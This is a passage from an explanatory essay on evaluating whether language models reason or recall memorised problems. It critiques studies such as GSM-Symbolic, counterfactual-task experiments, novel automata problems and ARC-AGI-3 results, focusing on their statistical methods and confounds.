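Next, the tester decides which values to allow. They should be whole numbers of at least 2, because multiplying by 1 removes a step. $t$ also needs an upper limit, because writing to the same friends 40 times a week is unrealistic. The answer should differ from 624, or a model that has memorized 624 would get the variant right. The arithmetic should also be about as hard as before, so the tester might require a three-digit answer like the original's.

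These conditions leave only seven variants, because just ten combinations of values keep the answer under 1,000 and three of those, including the original, give 624. A tester who wants 50 different calculations has to allow bigger numbers, such as 7-page letters to 6 friends 5 times a week, which makes 10,920 pages. Those variants are harder to calculate, so a model could do worse on them even if it hasn't memorized anything. To measure the effect of the harder arithmetic, the tester can give the model the bare multiplications from both sets and compare its scores.

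Conditions that concern the sense of the story are easier to overlook. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) found an example in a published set of variants. Andre catches 6 cods, and the question asks what the whole catch will sell for but gives the weights of only the first, the second and the last. This works for three fish, but the template let the number of fish vary, so the question has no answer. Models can lose marks on such a variant but not on the original, so mistakes like this tend to widen the gap between the two scores. In a set of 100 templates, one that always produced unanswerable variants would lower the variant score by up to one percentage point.

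### GSM-Symbolic

The cod problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known test of this kind. The researchers turned 100 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K into templates and generated 50 variants of each. They grouped the resulting 5,000 questions into 50 tests, each with one variant of every template. A program checked that the original values met each template's conditions and produced the original answer. The researchers also read ten variants per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved.

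They tested 25 models, from small open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. By their count, 21 of the 25 did better on the original questions than they typically did on the variants. The size of the drop varied a great deal:

| Model | Original 100 questions | Average on variants |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B Instruct | 92.0% | 88.3% |
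| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |

The paper's largest reported drop, 24.4 points for Gemma 7B, is probably a mistake in its table. The table lists the same score on the variants for Gemma 7B as for Gemma 7B Instruct, a different version that did much worse on the originals. A later replication found almost no drop for Gemma 7B.

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, scores stayed close to those on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered scores more, and changing both lowered them most. The researchers suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also proposed a much broader hypothesis, that current models cannot reason logically and instead "attempt to replicate the reasoning steps observed in their training data." They supported it with two further experiments, one that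 added irrelevant clauses and one that made the problems longer, which later sections discuss.

The variants alone only weakly support such a broad claim. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models tested, did equally well on the original problems and the variants, and o1-mini did slightly better on the variants. The smaller models did worse on the variants, but part of that drop could have been luck.

### How large a drop has to be

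Suppose a model gets 85 of 100 questions right. If the tester had happened to choose a different 100 questions of the same kind, the score would have been a little different. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{100}} \approx 0.036,$$

or about 3.6 percentage points. Scores from roughly 78% to 92% are therefore compatible with the same underlying ability. For the difference between two separate tests of this size, the standard error is about 5 points, so a drop of 5 points tells the tester very little.

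The 5,000 variants give a less precise estimate than 5,000 unrelated questions, which would have a standard error of only half a point, because the 50 variants of each template are so alike. A model that can't work out how many pages James writes will probably still fail if his name is changed. In the later replication, Gemma 2 27B Instruct got the original and all 50 variants right, or all of them wrong, for 56 of the 100 templates. For those templates, the extra variants add almost no information about how the model would do on other kinds of problem.

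Because of this similarity, the tester can measure a drop more precisely by comparing each original with its own variants, which cancels out differences in difficulty between templates. Suppose a model always solves 80 of the templates, never solves 10, and solves variants of the other 10 half the time, for an average of 85%. Only the last 10 add chance variation to its score on the originals, so the standard error is about 1.6 points instead of 3.6. A drop of 5 points would be about three times the standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance.

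Mirzadeh and colleagues used neither of these methods in their significance test. They asked whether the average of the 50 variant scores differed from the score on the originals, which they treated as exact. This left out the main source of uncertainty, since the original score comes from only 100 answers. Ivanova and two co-authors objected in 2025 and proposed a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that the results aren't significant under that test, but they rejected its assumptions. They argued that a system that truly reasons and solves the original should solve every version that differs only in the names, so its results should not vary.

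That is a reasonable standard for perfect reliability, but very few people would meet it, since anyone who makes occasional slips will get some versions wrong. The same problem affects their finding that Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores on the 50 tests differed by more than 12 points, which they take as a sign of fragile reasoning. A model with an independent 79% chance of solving each question, which was Gemma's average, would typically show a spread of about 18 points over 50 such tests. The spread shows that Gemma makes mistakes on some variants and not others, but it is little evidence of why.

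### Running the comparison again

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the same questions through 20 of the original 25 models and analysed the results with a method that accounts for the templates. They left out the four OpenAI models, mainly because of cost, and one other model for technical reasons.

For each model, they fitted an equation that predicts whether it will answer a question correctly:

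$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V + u_j.$$

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. $V$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so $\beta_1$ measures how much harder or easier the variants are. The last term, $u_j$, is a random intercept, which allows some templates $j$ to be harder than others. An equation that combines a random intercept with an effect common to all templates is a mixed-effects model.

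Długosz and colleagues used bootstrapping to estimate the uncertainty in $\beta_1$. Two thousand times for each model, they drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and fitted the equation to the answers for those templates. If nearly all of the estimates fall on the same side of zero, the effect is unlikely to come from the particular templates in the test. Drawing whole templates matters because drawing single questions would have treated the variants as independent again.

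Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change, and all eight did worse. The table gives the scores and the odds ratios, which are the odds of success on a variant divided by the odds on an original. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds are half as high on the variant.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for larger numbers | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
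| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |

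Even eight may be too many, because at the usual 5% threshold, 20 tests will produce one false alarm on average when nothing has changed. After a standard correction for multiple tests, only Phi-2's drop remained significant.

A drop that isn't statistically significant could still be real. With only 100 templates, the test can easily miss a moderate effect, and Llama 3 8B Instruct's 7.1-point drop was not significant. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was about 5 points. That would be surprising if the variants were no harder, but the models all answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. If the originals happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would do worse on the variants.

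### Larger numbers

The originals do appear to be easier in one respect. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers written as digits in the two sets and found that those in the variants tend to be larger. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, was 0.12. This means that at some cut-off, the share of numbers at or below it is 12 percentage points higher in the originals.

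Mirzadeh and colleagues widened the ranges a little to get enough values for 50 variants. They thought this was harmless because their models were very accurate at arithmetic with numbers of this size. When they checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B Instruct's answers, 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But if a problem needs four calculations, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 95.7% on GSM8K to 93.4% on the variants. Small arithmetic errors could therefore account for a drop of about two points.

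To allow for the larger numbers, Długosz and colleagues added a measure of number size to their equation. It is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, so a question containing 40 and 250 scores about 1.6 + 2.4 = 4.0. With this added, four of the eight drops were no longer significant, and they conclude that larger numbers account for the significance of those four.

Statistical significance alone can give the wrong impression of how much of the effect number size explains. Gemma 2B and Mathstral both ended up with an odds ratio of 0.49, yet only one of them counts as explained. For Gemma 2B, allowing for larger numbers moved the ratio only from 0.42 to 0.49, so most of the estimated effect remains. Number size explains much more for Phi-3.5-mini, where the ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59. It is a confound, but how much it explains varies widely between models.

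### Different causes in different models

Długosz and colleagues then tried to find out why the eight models did worse. They changed the worked examples at the start of the prompt so that the models would set out their solutions differently or write a short Python program for a computer to run.

When Phi-2 wrote out its own calculations, it solved 60% of the originals and 40% of the variants. In the Python version, where a computer did the arithmetic, it solved 63% and 67%. It could evidently set up the variants at least as well as the originals, so its trouble was mostly with calculating. Larger numbers explain only part of the drop in the ordinary format, which was still large after allowing for them. Phi-2 may have remembered some results from the originals that it could not reliably calculate, which would also fit its lower score on GSM1k.

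For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the drop appeared only with the usual worked examples and did not seem to come from larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for it except patterns learned in training. Llama 3 8B, by contrast, often returned no answer in the new natural-language formats, and its score on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% and then 16%. The researchers suggest that it could not follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time.

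The explanation for Gemma 2B is less convincing. Its drop in score on the variants disappeared when the worked examples began by listing the given quantities, and the researchers infer that it had trouble tracking which number belonged to which object. But compared with a simpler rewording, its score on the variants rose only from 10.9% to 14.5%, while its score on the originals fell from 21% to 12%. The gap closed mainly because the model got nine fewer originals right. A format that helped it track quantities should have helped with the originals too.

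All of these explanations come from comparing scores, and Długosz and colleagues say that confirming them would require looking inside the models. We also can't draw conclusions about frontier models from their results, because the largest model they tested has 27 billion parameters and all the models they tested are now old.

More recently, Singh and colleagues tested twelve models from 2025 or earlier, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, on five GSM-Symbolic variants of each template. The average drop across the fourteen settings was 2.4 points. The drop was 0.9 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium effort, but 5.2 for GPT-5.1 at medium effort. Two or three broken templates like the one about the cods would be enough to produce the average drop.

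### New stories for the same calculation

A model that can solve a problem with new numbers may still depend on a familiar story. Singh and colleagues therefore kept the numbers and the answer but changed what the problem was about, the reverse of GSM-Symbolic. In one case, a problem about a plague infecting people became one about a rumour spreading.

They had language models write the new problems in two ways. In one, the model was given only the worked solution and had to write a question to fit it. In the other, it was given the original question and had to change the facts but keep the numbers. A program then checked that the numbers matched, another model rejected questions that did not fit their answers, and the researchers discarded rewrites that were too similar to the original or to each other. Finally, human reviewers read all the remaining rewrites. Of 1,000 rewrites of the 100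 GSM8K questions behind GSM-Symbolic, 685 remained after these checks.

Another filter greatly affects the results. Singh and colleagues gave every rewrite to three other models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The strictest version of the filter removes every rewrite that all three solved. The milder versions keep some of these, depending on how similar their wording is to the original.

| Filter | Rewrites kept | Average drop | Drop for GPT-5 at medium effort |
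|---|---|---|---|
| None | 685 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Medium | 300 | 4.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Maximum | 111 | 12.0 points | 6.7 points |

The filter selects questions that models find hard, and questions that are hard for three models tend to be hard for others. Removing the easy questions from GSM8K itself should also lower scores, without any rewriting. The unfiltered figures are therefore the better measure of the effect of a new story. The average drop of about 28% in the paper's abstract comes from the maximum filter, applied to rewrites of questions that were already variants.

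Without the filter, scores still dropped significantly in 11 of the 14 settings, but not for GPT-5 at medium effort. Singh and colleagues used a paired test on the average score for each original question, which is more reliable than comparing two overall scores. Three of the models they tested had written some of the rewrites, which could have made the questions easier for them.

Some of the drop comes from rewrites that changed more than the story. In one version of a shopping problem, Arjun has $1,100 and spends all but $11. In another, Priya "spent $1100" and ends up with 1% of her money as change. The second version adds a percentage calculation and is also ambiguous. Priya is meant to have started with $1,100, so a model that took "spent" literally would get the wrong answer even if it reasoned correctly.

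### Saying the same thing in a more complicated way

*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger drops. Its benchmark, LogiQAte, has 1,108 questions covering formal logic, family relationships, number series and directions. The researchers compare each question with a more convoluted version meant to be logically equivalent. Their main comparison includes GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given no worked examples, GPT-5 scored 98% on the plain formal logic questions and 56% on the convoluted ones. Two undergraduates averaged up to 99% on both versions.

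This would be strong evidence that GPT-5 depends on familiar wording if the two versions were equivalent and equally hard, but the paper's examples cast doubt on both conditions. The paper rewrites "Humans are mammals" as a denial of the claim that, if something exists that isn't an animal, then some human isn't a mammal. Denying an "if … then" statement means asserting its first part and denying its second, so the new sentence says that all humans are mammals and that something exists that isn't an animal. This is a stronger claim than the original, even if the extra part is obviously true.

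A more serious problem is that one rewritten family puzzle is ambiguous. Borah and colleagues change "A is the brother of B" to say that A is the husband of B's sister-in-law. But that could also describe the husband of B's wife's sister, who isn't B's brother. People who are used to such puzzles may know which answer the setter wants, which could explain the students' high scores. Two reviewers approved the rewrites. An automated theorem prover checked the logic questions, but only before the researchers made them convoluted.

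Many of the other rewrites are plainly harder. The direction problems add detours that cancel out, such as walking 6 km north and later 6 km south, so a model has more steps to follow. GPT-5's score on these fell from 64% to 44%. In the number series, the researchers replace numbers with the names of planets or with 32-character strings produced by a standard scrambling function called MD5. A model has to decode the series before it can look for the pattern, which is a different task from continuing 2, 4, 6, 8. LogiQAte shows that models released in 2025 often fail when someone states a simple problem in a convoluted way, but it is much weaker evidence that they had been matching surface patterns when they solved the simple version.

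### Changing a question by degrees

When a drop in score between two versions of a question has several possible explanations, the drop alone gives the tester little evidence about which is right. If the tester changes the question in stages, the scores form a curve whose shape can help to distinguish the explanations.

A tester might begin with the original question, then change the names, then the numbers, then the story, and finally the story and numbers together, keeping the calculation equally hard. If the system is recalling a stored question, its accuracy should drop sharply at the first change that breaks the match. If it relies on a shortcut tied to the story, accuracy should drop only where the story changes. If it uses a sound method, accuracy should stay nearly constant. Mirzadeh and colleagues ran a small version of this test, changing names, then numbers, then both, but the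 larger numbers make their results difficult to interpret.

Borah and colleagues used three stages for their family puzzles: a direct statement of the relationship, an indirect one, and a longer indirect one. These are the scores without worked examples:

| Model | Direct | Indirect | Longer indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 46% | 45% |
| o4-mini | 69% | 59% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B | 42% | 26% | 19% |
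| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 26% | 21% |

Claude's score fell mostly at the first change and little at the second, while o4-mini's fell more at the second. Comparing only the first and last columns would have hidden this difference, because both models dropped 28 points overall. The data can't show that Claude relied on the familiar wording and o4-mini struggled with long chains of relationships, because each stage adds steps and possibly ambiguity as well as unfamiliar wording. To separate these effects, the tester would need a second set of puzzles that are equally long but use ordinary wording.

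### What a gap can show, and what no gap can show

When a model does worse on variants, the tester should first check whether the variants are harder than the originals, whether some have no answer, and whether a filter selected the hard ones. If these don't explain the gap, recall of the originals becomes a serious possibility, and the wrong answers can be much better evidence of it than the score. For example, a model that remembers the letter problem should sometimes give the original answer, 624, after the numbers have changed.

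Singh and colleagues found errors of this kind by accident. One of their rewrites mistakenly changed a drink from four-sixths water to 60% water, which changed the correct answer, but Llama 4 Maverick still gave the original one. A few such cases don't show how much of a model's score comes from recall. To measure that, a tester would have to compare how often wrong answers match the original answer with how often they would match by chance.

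Equal scores on originals and variants are good evidence against verbatim recall, provided the variants were not in the training data. GSM-Symbolic's questions have been public since 2024, so anyone testing a newer model should generate new ones from the templates. A test with 100 templates is also too small to detect recall that adds two or three points to a model's original score.

Changing only the numbers cannot rule out a shortcut that works for any numbers in that type of problem. For example, a program could multiply together all the numbers in a question, then multiply by 52 if it finds the words "a week" and "in a year". It would get the letter problem right for every name and every set of numbers, without representing letters, friends or pages. It would also get a new story right if the story used the same operations and the same two phrases. It would fail if James wrote 3 pages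 to one friend and 2 to another, because the answer would then require addition.

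## Changing the rules, or setting a task with no precedent

To catch a shortcut like the multiply-everything program, a tester has to change what the right procedure does. One way is to alter a rule of a familiar task that people normally take for granted, which makes it a counterfactual task. A more drastic way is to set a task without stating its rules and see whether the model can discover them.

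### Adding in base 9

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and each place is worth nine times the one to its right, so a column carries as soon as it reaches nine. The sum then goes like this:

- In the right-hand column, 7 + 2 is nine. Write 0 and carry 1.
- In the next column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1 is nine again. Write 0 and carry 1.
- The carried 1 goes into a new column, so the answer is 100.

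Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. They add up to 81, which is 9 × 9, or 100 in base 9.

This is the procedure that children learn at school, with nine in place of ten. Someone who understands the role of ten in that procedure should be able to make the change, but memorising that 7 and 2 make 9 is not enough. Wrong answers can also help identify the mistake, since a model that ignores the new rule will answer 89, and one that applies it in the first column but not the second will answer 90.

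Some sums don't test the rule at all. For example, 23 + 34 is 57 in both bases, because neither column reaches nine. If the tester picks two-digit base-9 numbers at random, the right-hand column doesn't carry for 45 of the 81 pairs of digits. The left-hand digits can't be 0, and they don't carry for 28 of their 64 pairs. The share of sums with no carry is therefore

$$\frac{45}{81}\times\frac{28}{64}\approx 0.24.$$

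A model that kept adding in base 10 would still get about a quarter of the sums right, so the tester should leave those sums out.

### Eleven tasks under changed rules

The best-known study of this kind, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM-2 on eleven tasks. The models had to add in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16, and to run and write programs in an invented version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. They also had to find the subject and verb in English sentences with a different word order, reason from premises that contradict common sense, and draw objects upside down or on their sides. The other tasks involved compass directions on a rotated grid, chords on retuned guitars, melodies in unusual keys, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and the card game SET with one rule changed.

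A model could fail such a task simply because it did not take in the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier control question to each task, whose answer still depends on the rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next: after 28 comes 30. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start. These are GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual rule | Changed rule | Control question |
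|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers (base 10, then base 9) | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal (knights and bishops swapped) | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Placing three objects on a grid from compass directions (grid turned by 180°) | 98% | 9% | 100% |

GPT-4 could nearly always state the consequences of the new rule, but often could not apply it. The 9% score understates its ability a little, because an answer counted only if all three objects were in the right place. GPT-4 placed 36% of the individual objects correctly, down from 99%.

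Wu and colleagues stress that scores stayed above chance on most tasks, but how much this shows depends on the task. A random guess at a sum is almost never right, so GPT-4's 38.6% in base 9 is good evidence that it had some ability to add in that base, though an unreliable one. In the chess task, half the openings were legal, so guessing would score 50%. With 400 openings, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so GPT-4's 53.6% is too close to 50% to count as evidence of any ability. The chess result is more damaging because GPT-4 knew where the pieces stood and was good at judging ordinary openings, yet little or none of that skill carried over to the changed rules.

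The researchers conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. This seems to describe the scores correctly, but it leaves open how much of the shortfall occurred because the models lacked the necessary procedure and how much because they had it but didn't use it.

Telling GPT-4 to think step by step raised its score from 21% to 61% on the altered SET game and from 23.4% to 38.6% on base-9 addition, but lowered it from 82.3% to 60.2% in base 8. Adding sixteen worked examples to the prompt helped much more, raising the scores to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. Wu and colleagues emphasise that a gap remained in base 9 and that the gains were levelling off, but the gap had shrunk from about 60 points to less than 12. There are 5,184 possible two-digit sums in base 9, so sixteen examples can't have supplied the answers.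 GPT-4 could evidently carry out the procedure fairly well after seeing worked examples, so its 38.6% score without them understated its ability.

### Harder, or only less familiar?

The changed tasks may also be harder, and Wu and colleagues admit that they could not always prevent this. A musician who has to name the fifth note of a tune in an unusual key may recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, which adds a step. A model may likewise add in base 9 by converting both numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. This method is sound, but it takes four calculations instead of one, and the model can make a mistake in any of them.

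Difficulty doesn't explain all of the results. GPT-4 scored 74.0% in base 16 but 56.5% in base 11, even though base 16 looks harder because it needs six extra digits (the letters A to F) and base 11 needs only one. The most likely reason is that base 16, unlike base 11, is common in computing. The rotated grid provides even clearer evidence. PaLM-2, a weaker model on most of the tasks, placed all three objects correctly 91% of the time on the grid turned by 180°, compared with 84% on the ordinary one. The rotated grid therefore can't be very hard for language models in general, and GPT-4's drop to 9% must have more to do with GPT-4 than with the task. Wu and colleagues suggest that the two models were trained on different data.

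Practice with the usual rules also interferes with people's performance under changed ones. A typist who has used one keyboard for years will make mistakes if two keys are swapped, even though she knows where they are. Wu and colleagues accept that people may do worse under changed rules when short of time, but expect them to recover if they have time to think and revise. To test this plausible hypothesis, researchers could give people and models the same altered tasks, with and without a tight limit on time or reasoning. If extra time removed the drop for people but extra reasoning did not remove it for a model, the model's failure would look much less like the interference seen in people.

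### Common tasks and likely answers

A task can be unusual without any change to its rules if its correct answer is an unlikely piece of text. Because language models are trained to predict the next word, a method called autoregression, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that the models would do better on tasks that are common in the training text, and when the right answer is likely text. They expected this even for tasks with a single correct answer, where likelihood should be irrelevant.

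Shift ciphers make a good test. They replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, but neither is harder to decode. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer has the right number of words, and its first four words are the right length. GPT-4 seems to have picked up some of the structure of the coded message and filled in the rest with plausible English.

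GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the calculation that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of likely answers by keeping the task fixed and varying how likely the text was. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it wasn't. Each comparison uses the same rule in both conditions, so it avoids the main objection to the base 9 test.

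People would also find the likely messages easier, because someone who has decoded half of a sentence can often guess the rest. Using expectations to repair a slip is sensible, but it becomes a fault when the expectation overrides the letters, as it did with the apocalypse. The 13% on the unlikely messages would be nearly impossible to reach by guessing alone, so GPT-4's performance is best explained as a mixture of decoding and guessing.

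A year later the same group repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. Because scores this high can make a difference hard to detect, the researchers made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, the model was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy also still depended on how likely the answer was, ranging on shift ciphers from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely.

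Before answering, o1 also used far more tokens on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost identical. Counting tokens is a useful check when a model gets nearly everything right, but a higher count suggests, if anything, that the model was working out the rare version rather than imitating.

Between GPT-4 and o1, the gap between common and rare tasks mostly closed, but the effect of likely answers shrank less. Both models are old, and their scores shouldn't be taken to describe current ones. Repeating the base-9 test on a current model would not show much either, because the model may have had plenty of practice. Wu and colleagues published all their problems and the models' responses in 2023, and *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes sums in the same five bases. A tester who wants to measure transfer needs a less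 familiar rule, such as base 9 with the digit symbols in a scrambled order.

### New problems in a textbook subject

Another approach is to write new problems in a subject whose standard exercises are all over the internet. In January 2026, Shelat, Raval and colleagues did this in *Beyond Memorization* with deterministic finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one letter at a time. An automaton has a fixed number of states, and each letter moves it from one state to another. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting.

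A standard exercise is to design an automaton that accepts exactly those strings of a's and b's whose third-to-last letter is a. The machine has to track the last three letters, each of which can be a or b, so it needs 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. A program can check the whole design, so nobody has to judge whether it looks right.

Shelat and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast three sets of questions:

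| Questions | Number | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and basic facts | 50 | 100% for all three models |
| Design problems with solutions online | 90 | 84.2% to 89.5% |
| New design problems | 180 | 20.67% to 59.12% |

(None of the models' scores on the 90 published problems corresponds to a whole number of problems, so the researchers must have averaged some results or left some problems out.)

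A program generated 120 of the new problems. For each one, it created a random machine with five to eight states, worked out an algebraic expression for the strings the machine accepts, and gave the model only the expression. The researchers wrote the other 60 by hand, combining conditions that textbooks rarely put together. They checked that these 60 did not appear in the first 100 Google results, standard textbooks or popular online repositories.

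Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models' success on the published problems comes mainly from memorisation, but their results don't justify this because the new problems are also harder. Their example is a new problem in which the fourth-to-last letter must be a and "bb" must never come before an a. All three models solved the original third-to-last problem and failed this one. The researchers say the two require similar reasoning, but the smallest automaton has 8 states for the original and 17 for the new one. On their own scale for generated problems, 8 states is medium and 13 or more is hard. To isolate the effect of novelty, they would need to compare published and new problems with the same number of states.

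One reported error is better evidence of recall than the scores are. Gemini's automaton for the new problem wrongly accepted "aaa", which has no fourth-to-last letter, and "aabbaba", which breaks both conditions. Both strings have "a" as their third-to-last letter, so the automaton for the original problem would have accepted them too. Two strings aren't enough to establish that Gemini was partly answering the old question. Running all the wrong automata on strings for which the old and new answers differ would show how often they give the old answer.

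Another way to separate difficulty from unfamiliarity is to give people the same new problems. In *A2RBench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) had language models invent rules for transforming sequences, grids and cubes. A solver has to infer the rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. On a representative subset, people scored 68.5% and the best model tested scored 39.8%. The problems are hard for people too, but that difficulty doesn't explain the gap of almost 29 points.

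Some of the errors by people and models may come from flaws in the problems. Ma and colleagues write each rule as a program, write a second program to reverse it, and check that the second undoes the first. This ensures that each input has one correct output under the rule, but not that the examples are enough to identify the rule. One of their rules moves the item in position *i* of a sequence to position *i* × *k*, continuing from the beginning if that runs past the end. Here *k* is the smallest number above 1 that shares no factor with the length of the sequence. If all the examples had odd lengths, *k* would be 2 every time, and a solver couldn't tell from them that a sequence of 14 items requires a *k* of 3.

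### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of turn-based puzzle games with several levels and no stated rules or goal. The player has to find out what each action does, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The benchmark measures how many actions the player needs, so solving a level by trial and error earns little credit. The foundation says humans can solve all 135 environments because at least two people without special training solved each one. This doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

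In the spring, every frontier model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The models repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Breakout. In one game about combinations of keys, GPT-5.5 wrote that there were bricks at the top and a paddle, and that the object in the middle might be the ball, and it then used its actions to play the wrong game.

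In another game, Opus won the first level in 37 actions with a false theory of how it worked. It believed that clicking would teleport its character, but the game was about matching and pushing shapes. The first level was so simple that the mistake did no harm, but Opus took the same theory into the second level and never recovered. A tester who looked only at the first level would have concluded that Opus understood the game.

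Familiar patterns displacing what was on the screen were not the only cause of the low scores. In a game called cd82, Opus noticed that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never combined the two observations into a plan. No frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past that game's first level. Then OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described running the company's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, which retained the model's reasoning between turns and used compaction, a way of condensing a long history so the model can keep working. Sol solved all six levels of cd82. Opus is a different model and might not have done the same, but at least some of the apparent inability to form a theory may have come from losing earlier reasoning.

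In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for OpenAI's newest model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model has to decide what to write down and carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between turns and uses OpenAI's compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
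|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's 62.7% is the figure to use in comparisons with other models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Comparing 62.7% with 7.8% still shows an enormous improvement within a few months. But 62.7% is a poor estimate of how many of the games Astra can learn. With its reasoning retained, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting, far above its best result in the Standard harness, so most of what it lost there must have come from having to manage its own notes.

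The 99.9% is better evidence of what Astra can do when it doesn't have to manage its memory that way. As ARC Prize describes them, the adapter's features preserve the model's own work and give it no information about the games. So the warnings reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation, seem misplaced for ARC-AGI-3. But a user who runs Astra without those features shouldn't expect results like these.

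Astra's working also looks different from that of the spring models. It kept short notes on the state of the game, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program for a maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. Opus had failed to make this kind of check when it won a level on a false theory. The spring failures were limits of particular models in a particular harness, and they don't support the general claim that language models can only match new situations to old ones.

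At maximum effort in the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But that baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who gave up, and the participants had no scratch pad. The games are also closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, which ARC Prize gives as a limit of the test. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

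### How new is new?

All these tests assume the task is unfamiliar, but testers usually can't see the training data. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their altered tasks probably appear online, so the true gap could be larger than the one they measured. Shelat and colleagues could search only what Google and the popular repositories had indexed, so they would have missed private course material or practice problems that a developer had generated for training.

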